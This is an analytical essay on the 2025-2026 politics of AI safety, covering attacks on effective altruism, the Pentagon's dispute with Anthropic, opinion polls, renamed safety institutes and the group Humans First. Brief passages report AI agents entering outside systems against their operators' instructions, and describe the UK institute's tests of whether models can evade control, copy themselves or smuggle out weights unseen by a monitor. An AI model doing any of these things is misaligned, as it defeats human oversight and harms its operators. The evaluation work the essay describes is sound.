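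The Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, set up a system of licensed independent auditors and require companies to disclose their safety plans. In exchange, it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the bill the best federal framework anyone has proposed but thinks Congress should reject it as written, because a court might read "specifically regulating" broadly. He expects that most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three state laws on catastrophic risk. This dispute was over the bill's text, and some of the sharpest objections came from people whom Sacks would call doomers.

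### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the most influential case against the movement. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

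In November Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few people in effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried (Fortune (2025)). The funding figures largely support her claim about the money, but they do not show that the groups created the distrust, which could equally have come from people's own experience of AI or worries about their jobs.

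Sacks's two accusations involve different motives. A company that exaggerates a danger to hobble its rivals is cynical, while donors who fund a cause because they fear extinction are sincere, even if they are wrong. Both could exist, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The charge about start-ups is also weak in California's case, given Andreessen Horowitz's own concession. It would be fairer to say that Anthropic can live with transparency rules more easily than some competitors because it already publishes much of what the rules require.

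### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a post on X on 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong-arm" the military in a dispute over a contract. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him without a date, next to a Defense Department post from mid-September, more than six months later. The fullest account of the dispute is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

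The department had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under terms that had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. Congress created the power to designate supply chain risks to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

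Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, in the post that mocked the company's "defective altruism".

Neither of the disputed restrictions had much to do with effective altruism. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. It did not cite extinction as a reason for either restriction. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon complained about the contract terms and about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

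The courts have disagreed about the government's motive. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, an unlikely message to send to a suspected saboteur. In an earlier ruling she had quoted Hegseth's "sanctimonious rhetoric" line as part of the evidence of retaliation, Law & Crime reported, so his wording helped the company in her court. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. It found the Pentagon's decision reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

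On either reading, the refusal came before the label. A company with no ties to the movement would probably have been treated much the same for refusing publicly, though it might have been called something else. The insult did help to divide people by party. The same day, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, defended Anthropic's limits as "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026)). On the effective altruists' own forum, in a thread titled *Department of War*: “We don’t trade with ants”, one commenter said they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a problem with half of the American political spectrum and was about to make it worse, even though AI safety did not have to divide the parties.

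### The 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its chief target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The committee spent about $8 million against him, while groups that favour safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million for him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

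Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most of the vote counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)). Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policy as Bores, so the industry committee did not gain an ally. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin is on Bores's side, and $19 million of friendly advertising must also have helped.

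The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia campaigned openly against AI industry money and won his race for the state Senate. His victory suggests that a Republican can defy party leaders on AI safety and still win election, at least in a local race where voters know him.

These two races are weak evidence. By late June the AI committees had spent more than $50 million across 35 elections. The safety side accounted for nearly $28 million, about two-thirds of which went to Bores. Both sides mostly backed incumbents, who usually win anyway. Voters also had other priorities, since a survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues. Neither Rogelberg nor Axios reports that effective altruism was an issue in New York, where the fight was over industry money and who should write the rules.

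### After Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with new abilities to find and exploit software flaws, and offered it first to organizations that could use it for defence. Ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it, although in February Trump had banned Anthropic's products from the government.

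Policy then changed quickly. Bullock describes how the White House, after months of dismissing such dangers, ordered a voluntary programme under the National Security Agency to test the most advanced models for cyberattack abilities before release. Officials also discussed compulsory licensing, modelled on drug approval. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a related Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Critics had cited licensing in 2023 as the main example of what Open Philanthropy's network was trying to slip into law, and three years later an administration hostile to effective altruism was improvising a version of it.

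This case is unusually good evidence about how a messenger's reputation affects the response to a warning. The warning came from Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of fear-mongering and Hegseth of "defective altruism", and the company's reputation with the administration had worsened. Officials acted because the model had abilities that their own experts could check. Trahan, too, wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act. Hostility to Anthropic may have made the June order harsher than necessary, but it did not stop the government from taking the danger seriously.

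But the change was narrow. Officials took up cyberattacks, which already threaten banks and power stations, and said much less about people losing control of AI, the founders' central concern. They also acted through orders and voluntary arrangements that a president can drop. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the White House described its testing framework to a handful of companies in August without publishing the details. California has since gone further by enacting two laws on independent assessment and auditing of AI.

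The label does not seem to have decided any of the six measures. Company opposition and the cost of compliance better explain SB 1047's veto, senators of both parties rejected the moratorium, and Mythos did more for federal action than any campaign had. But these proposals all got far enough to leave a record, and a bad reputation may do most of its harm earlier, when a legislator's aide decides whose call to return or an advocacy group stays off a list of sponsors to avoid embarrassing the bill's author. Nobody counts these decisions, and the closest thing to evidence of one is the Center for AI Safety's absence from SB 53's sponsors.

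## Did the 2026 campaign against effective altruism weaken support for AI safety?

In September 2026 the Trump administration began answering warnings about human extinction by attacking effective altruism. Polls over the next five weeks show no sign that this reduced the general public's support for AI safety. It may still have reduced concern among Republicans, and the polls could easily have missed that. Warnings, incidents and attacks all came within days of one another, and no pollster seems to have asked Republicans the same question just before and just after.

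### Coxon's resignation and the "hoax"

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) describes his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but too weak for the pressure they were under. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build AI that improves itself.

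Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human wishes. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views by then.

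On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a three-step framework for slowing AI development to allow more time to manage the risks. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it immediately, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). In the weeks before, AI agents had also reportedly gotten into outside systems against their operators' instructions.

Trump replied on the Monday, telling Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, and in another post he said a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. By Tuesday the Defense Department had posted its slogan about Americanism, and its under secretary Emil Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported. David Sacks, by now a former AI czar,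 repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On Wednesday, according to Mathur, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the message that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country".

The longest attack came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military. In Sankar (2026), *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press on 14 September, he called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety. He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group who claim special insight into the future and the right to make others comply. Two days later the conservative site Townhall reported his criticism in Bolt (2026), *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*.

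In the remarks quoted from that week, Trump attacked the fear of AI, while Sankar and the Pentagon attacked the people thought to be behind that fear. A Republican who stopped worrying about AI that week might therefore have been following Trump's opinion of the risk without having heard of effective altruism.

The movement was an easy target for a Republican administration: Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left. But it also had critics who were not defending the administration. In the same week, Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accused the rationalist community of incubating abusive experiments and race science, and asked why the public should trust its alumni on AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complained that mainstream debate treats conclusions drawn from cult-like beliefs about AI as settled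 fact.

### The case against slowing down

Along with the insults, the administration argues that whichever country leads in AI will dominate, so American caution would hand the advantage to China. Forlini adds that officials feared a slowdown could crash a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and had used it on Amodei's company.

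The argument about China is serious, but it concerns the drawbacks of slowing down, not whether the danger exists. If people could lose control of a very powerful AI, building it first would be no victory. An international slowdown would largely address the worry about China if each country could verify that the other was complying. Trump quickly rejected the idea. Yet The New Daily reports that lower-level American and Chinese officials had been planning to meet that month to discuss the risks of AI, which suggests that they did not consider those risks a hoax.

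Fear of a falling stock market is a weaker reason, at least for anyone who takes the danger seriously, because it would count against regulating any industry that excites investors. The claim about existing powers is partly true, as the export-control order against Fable 5 had shown in June. But how well those powers work depends on the president's judgement, and this president had just called the risk a hoax.

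Sankar's best point is his objection that a small, wealthy network wants to restrict other people's access to the most important technology of the century. Someone who thinks the technology is dangerous can share that objection, and Coxon came close to doing so when he said that companies shouldn't decide alone. The two would disagree about the remedy, because Sankar sees restriction as a seizure of control, while Coxon sees the race to build the technology as one.

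### Polls after the attack

The first poll began the day after Trump's remark to Huang. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results that names no pollster, describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of 4 points. Asked which they prioritized most on AI, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. Among Republicans, the figures were 73% and 18%.

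This result is less impressive than it looks, because the sheet doesn't define "safety". The word could mean protecting children or jobs as easily as preventing extinction, and few people will say they are against it. Without a named pollster or sponsor, readers also can't judge whether someone chose the question to get this answer. But the same survey has better evidence about the president's influence. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump put safety first, so at least 45% (73 minus 28) chose safety without believing that he did.

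Many Republicans were also undecided about Trump's AI policy. While 77% approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Most of the rest were unsure (42%) rather than opposed (18%). A party cue could still have persuaded many of the undecided later.

Larger news organizations soon reported similar worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

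The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed adults in September and published the results on 8 October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, which was the administration's main argument. People in both parties worried about the pace, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

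The clearest party division came in October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports a poll with *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, found that 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The share was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. The overall figure is much lower than Politico's 63%, mainly because it counts only people who called the risk high and leaves out those who called it moderate.

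### Did Republicans become less worried?

A proper answer would require comparing responses to the same question before and after 14 September. The available surveys used different questions, but they show how far apart the parties were at different times. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) describes a survey from June 2025, and YouGov asked its question in March 2026.

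| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
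| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

These polls do not establish that the split between the parties is growing or that the campaign caused it. YouGov asked about any technology, which could include nuclear weapons, and about concern instead of high risk. The parties' relative levels of worry had also been shifting for years. Pew found that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021 but that the difference had disappeared by 2025, long before officials vilified effective altruism.

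The last two rows are the most informative because they come from the same people. Republicans and Democrats were no further apart on extinction than on whether AI is bad for society. They were much further apart on whether AI carries a high risk of increasing economic inequality (66% against 36%), a concern unrelated to effective altruism. If the campaign worked mainly by discrediting "doomers", the gap on extinction should be unusually wide. The pattern looks more like a general difference in how the parties feel about AI, which Trump's enthusiasm for the technology may have increased.

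Stigma would have lowered concern in both parties, and Democrats show little sign of that. But the campaign could have lowered Republican concern without the polls showing a fall. If, to use invented figures, Coxon's warning and the incidents raised it by eight points and the president's posts lowered it by five, polls would show a rise of three points, and commentators would conclude that the campaign had backfired. Forlini suggests something like this when she writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began, but the Politico figure she cites is a single measurement, which can't show growth.

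Public unease was also rising before September. In Gallup's annual AI survey (2026), the share of Republicans expressing at least some trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. YouGov found growing concern during 2025 that AI would end the human race. More bad news came during the attacks, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns before the end of September, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

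Ordinary polls are too small to detect the effect that earlier experiments suggest. A pollster would need about 1,600 Republicans in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change among them on a question that divides them evenly. A poll of 1,000 people includes perhaps 350 Republicans, enough to detect a change of about 11 points.

### How many people know what effective altruism is?

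Hardly any Americans knew about effective altruism before the campaign. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, and 12% said they had heard of it, but the researchers estimated that only 1–2% really had.

This probably limited the damage, though it also meant that many people first heard about the movement through the attacks. Forlini suggests the opposite may have happened, with the administration giving effective altruism the biggest platform it has ever had. Repeating the same survey would show how many people now recognize the name and what Republicans think of it, but no new round seems to have appeared since September.

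Wide concern also doesn't necessarily put much pressure on politicians. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A Republican legislator could therefore have sided with Trump with little risk of losing votes, even if many voters thought extinction was likely. Coxon's warning may have changed this, though ABC's October question about risks doesn't measure how people would vote.

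### Federal action after September

President Trump held to his message on 21 September, when he mocked warnings of an apocalypse and promised to speed up, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). Eight days later he met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, and the executives signed an accord to regulate themselves, which Trump called a "constitution". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it.

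Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. In October Trump called people who refused to use the new term "THE ENEMY!" The order came two weeks after his officials attacked the community that did most to make superintelligence a subject of public debate. Chemists had treated Drexler's word "nanotechnology" in much the same way.

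The accord and the order did little to restrain anyone, but they suggest that the administration felt some pressure to respond to the warnings. If the president had thought the public believed him about the hoax, he would have had less reason to gather the companies and announce that they would police themselves. By 21 October he had also announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". As far as public announcements show, the attack on effective altruism also did not undo the cybersecurity testing that began after Mythos.

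The campaign's effect on Congress is harder to judge. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, stood with Trump and the executives after the White House meeting. In October ABC News described lawmakers as still weighing what action to take, if any. The main federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, had a Republican co-author and had already run into trouble over its limits on state laws. A delay in the weeks before an election would therefore be weak evidence that the label had frightened Republicans off. It would be stronger evidence if Republicans who supported federal safety rules in the summer had withdrawn their support after 14 September, but there is no clear public case of this.

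Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, reports that Trump went on praising the "riches" AI would bring even after Republicans did badly in the midterm elections on 3 November. Porter also describes growing grassroots opposition to AI, much of it about data centres. Some politicians may conclude from the results that opposing AI wins votes, but a candidate can oppose AI by promising lower electricity bills, without mentioning the risk of losing control of it.

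### Britain and China

Effective altruism is not a partisan insult in British or Chinese politics, so those countries give a rough idea of how concern about AI safety fares without the label. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, which is close to the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel of AI researchers doubted. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham is Labour, and a Conservative government set up the country's first taskforce on advanced AI in 2023, so both parties have taken up the concern in government.

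But Britain still has no law to match. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, and Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come first. A prime minister risks little by endorsing the founders' central concern if doing so places no obligations on British companies.

The Chinese example is more surprising. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Early that month, China's economic planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

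China has no competing parties to turn AI safety into a test of loyalty, but that also makes the motives behind the essay hard to judge. China's leaders may sincerely worry that AI could escape the party's control as well as humanity's. They would also gain if a warning persuaded the Americans, who are ahead, to slow down. Sacks and Trump could cite the essay as proof that only China benefits from warnings about AI, while Amodei could cite it as a sign that a joint slowdown is possible. Whether China accepts inspections of its own companies would be much better evidence of its motives than anything published in its journals.

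Leaders in both countries can evidently discuss loss of control with less fear of ridicule than an American Republican can, but that doesn't mean they will do more about it. The United States has the leading companies, so it has more to lose from restraint, and that alone could explain much of its government's resistance. Without the label, the concern seems to reach speeches and official journals more easily, but binding limits on AI companies are difficult to impose in any country.

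## Does distancing AI safety from its founding movement work?

Burnham's warning of 30 November drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Changing a name is one way to separate concern about AI from the community that first raised it. Campaigners have also recruited people who are clearly not effective altruists, and have used the movement's money to start groups under other leaders. The British institute's research continued under the new name, and some of the new recruits are genuine allies. But the best-documented group started this way, Humans First, gave opponents a better story than they had before.

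### Two renamed institutes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in Munich on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. He also told the UK Parliament that the staff had always had these priorities. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying their work "won't change".

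The government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the reaction, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned about the closer ties to defence. Loss of control stayed on the agenda. In his letter, Kyle cited Bengio's international report and said risks might come "from the models themselves". Nanotechnology's risk agenda had narrowed in the opposite direction.

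The AI Security Institute's later work supports Kyle's account. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes a team that studies whether AI systems can get around the measures meant to control them. Its researchers wrote 50 tasks to test the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. In a related test, a system must smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI noticing. The institute's alignment team also explained its plans on LessWrong, which it would hardly have done if the institute were trying to hide its links to the rationalists. The team wrote there that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond human-level AI.

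The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also made the center industry's main contact in government and asked it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. The statement does not mention loss of control, and it raises covert behaviour by AI only in connection with adversaries' systems. The word "demonstrable" has much the same effect as the National Research Council's 2006 rule, which excluded any danger without reliable data.

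Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and global competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the center as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao's view now looks closer to the truth. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the center's director resigned in July 2026 after three months. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and said that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

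The American figures for the period before the change come from a wiki page, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The British figures for staff and annual funding come from the AI Security Institute itself, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the funding increase.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated remit afterwards | Security and crime, plus risks from the models themselves | "Demonstrable" security risks, and support for American industry |
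| Explicitly dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Nothing, but loss of control goes unmentioned |
| Money before | £100 million announced in 2023 | $10 million to start |
| Money afterwards | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised in October 2026 | A House committee backed a bill to authorize funding in June 2026 |
| Staff afterwards | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", with an acting director from July 2026 |
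| Published work afterwards | Continued, including on control and alignment | Had stopped by November 2026 |

The two governments changed the names within four months of each other and the institutes then fared very differently, so the name can't have mattered much. A duller name didn't save NASA's search for alien signals either. Political support seems to matter more. But the American center might have fared even worse as a "safety" institute, since a Republican, Jay Obernolte, wrote the bill to put it into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Neither government gave effective altruism as a reason for the change, so this is an imperfect test of distancing.

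The British institute has since brought the founders' concern to a prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had also found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five. But Burnham had another reason to speak, because an AI-assisted attack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before.

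The institute's powers are still fairly weak. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective but point out that it can't legally compel a company to share a model.

### New messengers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The preamble mentioned economic obsolescence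 and lost freedoms as well as extinction, so people could sign for different reasons, but they all asked for the same ban, which goes much further than the 2015 open letter.

Some of the religious and conservative critics became concerned about AI independently of AI safety's founding movement. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* programme, objects mainly to transhumanism, which he thinks should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. He considers the extinction warnings exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on.

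On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs therefore didn't need to cite anyone in the founding movement to raise its concern. A judge could still reject the case on a point of business law without considering whether the warnings are right.

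A group's demands show better than its slogans whether it has adopted the original concern. The statement and the lawsuit would both stop the most advanced AI, so they pass this test. So does a May 2026 letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

Ordinary supporters often care more about problems other than extinction. At a New York meeting in March, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance, according to Spitfire News. A student there feared for entry-level jobs, and a therapist had patients who took their problems to flattering chatbots. The organizers did say that AI might outthink people and kill them all, but they also backed a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots, which would do nothing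 to prevent extinction. Widespread opposition to data centres might help by slowing AI down, but a company that can't build in one town will usually try another.

Other new messengers are repeating the original warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to explain that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

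Concern about AI safety is harder to dismiss as one movement's obsession when a broad coalition raises it. But legislators can then more easily address only part of the concern, because a law on children's chatbots can satisfy many of the coalition's members.

### Humans First

Humans First organized the New York meeting. Its history shows the risks of building a new group with the movement's help. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account. Allen began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, and the center lent it money to start.

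Open Philanthropy seems to have contributed indirectly. The center made the loan, and Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) says simply that the early funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Humans First began with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist and a founder of Women for Trump. Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety group, recommended her because she could draw crowds.

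In March The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, called the group "astroturf", a sponsor's campaign disguised as a grassroots movement. It argued that effective altruists had built a "censorship vehicle" and packaged it for conservatives, and that the group's website did not name its founders. David Sacks shared the article while about 75 people were at the New York meeting, and his post had over 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Elon Musk called the article "troubling".

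The organizers did not deny where the group came from. One told Spitfire News about the center's role when asked, and another told NBC News that the group would repay the loan from donations. Allen said he had "not been head-hunted and stooged". The center denied that effective altruists had used it to plant the group, and said that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, "the better". Kremer told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. She told the Washington Examiner that her group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that he had given the center nothing for several years. But Humans First had not repaid the loan by the summer, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

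Schachtel was right about the group's origins, since staff of the center set it up and the center funded its start. His claim about censorship has much less support. In its main campaign, the group asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies, and the May letter called for models to be reviewed before release. He is also on one side of the dispute, as a policy adviser to the advocacy group Innovation Council Action.

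"Astroturf" describes the launch of Humans First better than what came later. In July the group held a national day of protest against data centres. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Their political views varied, and few knew much about Humans First beyond its name. They had their own dispute with a local data centre, so the protest was genuine, but it was little evidence of grassroots concern about losing control of AI.

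In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. She said the left and right speak to their supporters too differently to share an organization. In Transformer's assessment, the criticism also played a significant part. The left wing began to form its own group, McCoy left, and Allen left because he had wanted a nonpartisan organization.

The change did not satisfy the critics. In June, Berrien accused the group in *Fake MAGA?* of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to organize protests. Another critic objected to its use of a progressive fundraising platform. Changing the chair could not address an accusation about who had founded and paid for the group. Kremer also brought her own bad reputation. Nathan Leamer, of the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. Some progressives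 hesitated to join the New Jersey protest because of the group's politics.

The group gained Bannon's signature and meetings with lawmakers, but no public policy change can be traced to it. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax four months after the letter from his loyal supporters.

### Should campaigners disclose their ties?

Supporters of quiet, credentialed work can cite the access it has won. The Horizon fellows worked for senators of both parties. Britain's institute has hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence services, and it tests leading models before their release. But access is only a means of influencing policy, and nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow's presence produced a law. The British institute is also poor evidence for secrecy, because it publishes its leaders' backgrounds.

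Some donors may have preferred the quiet approach. Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, wrote that his organization openly tried to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws and could not get money from traditional donors. He expected the organization to close within 30 days without funding. This is at best evidence of what donors would fund, and they may have had other doubts about his organization.

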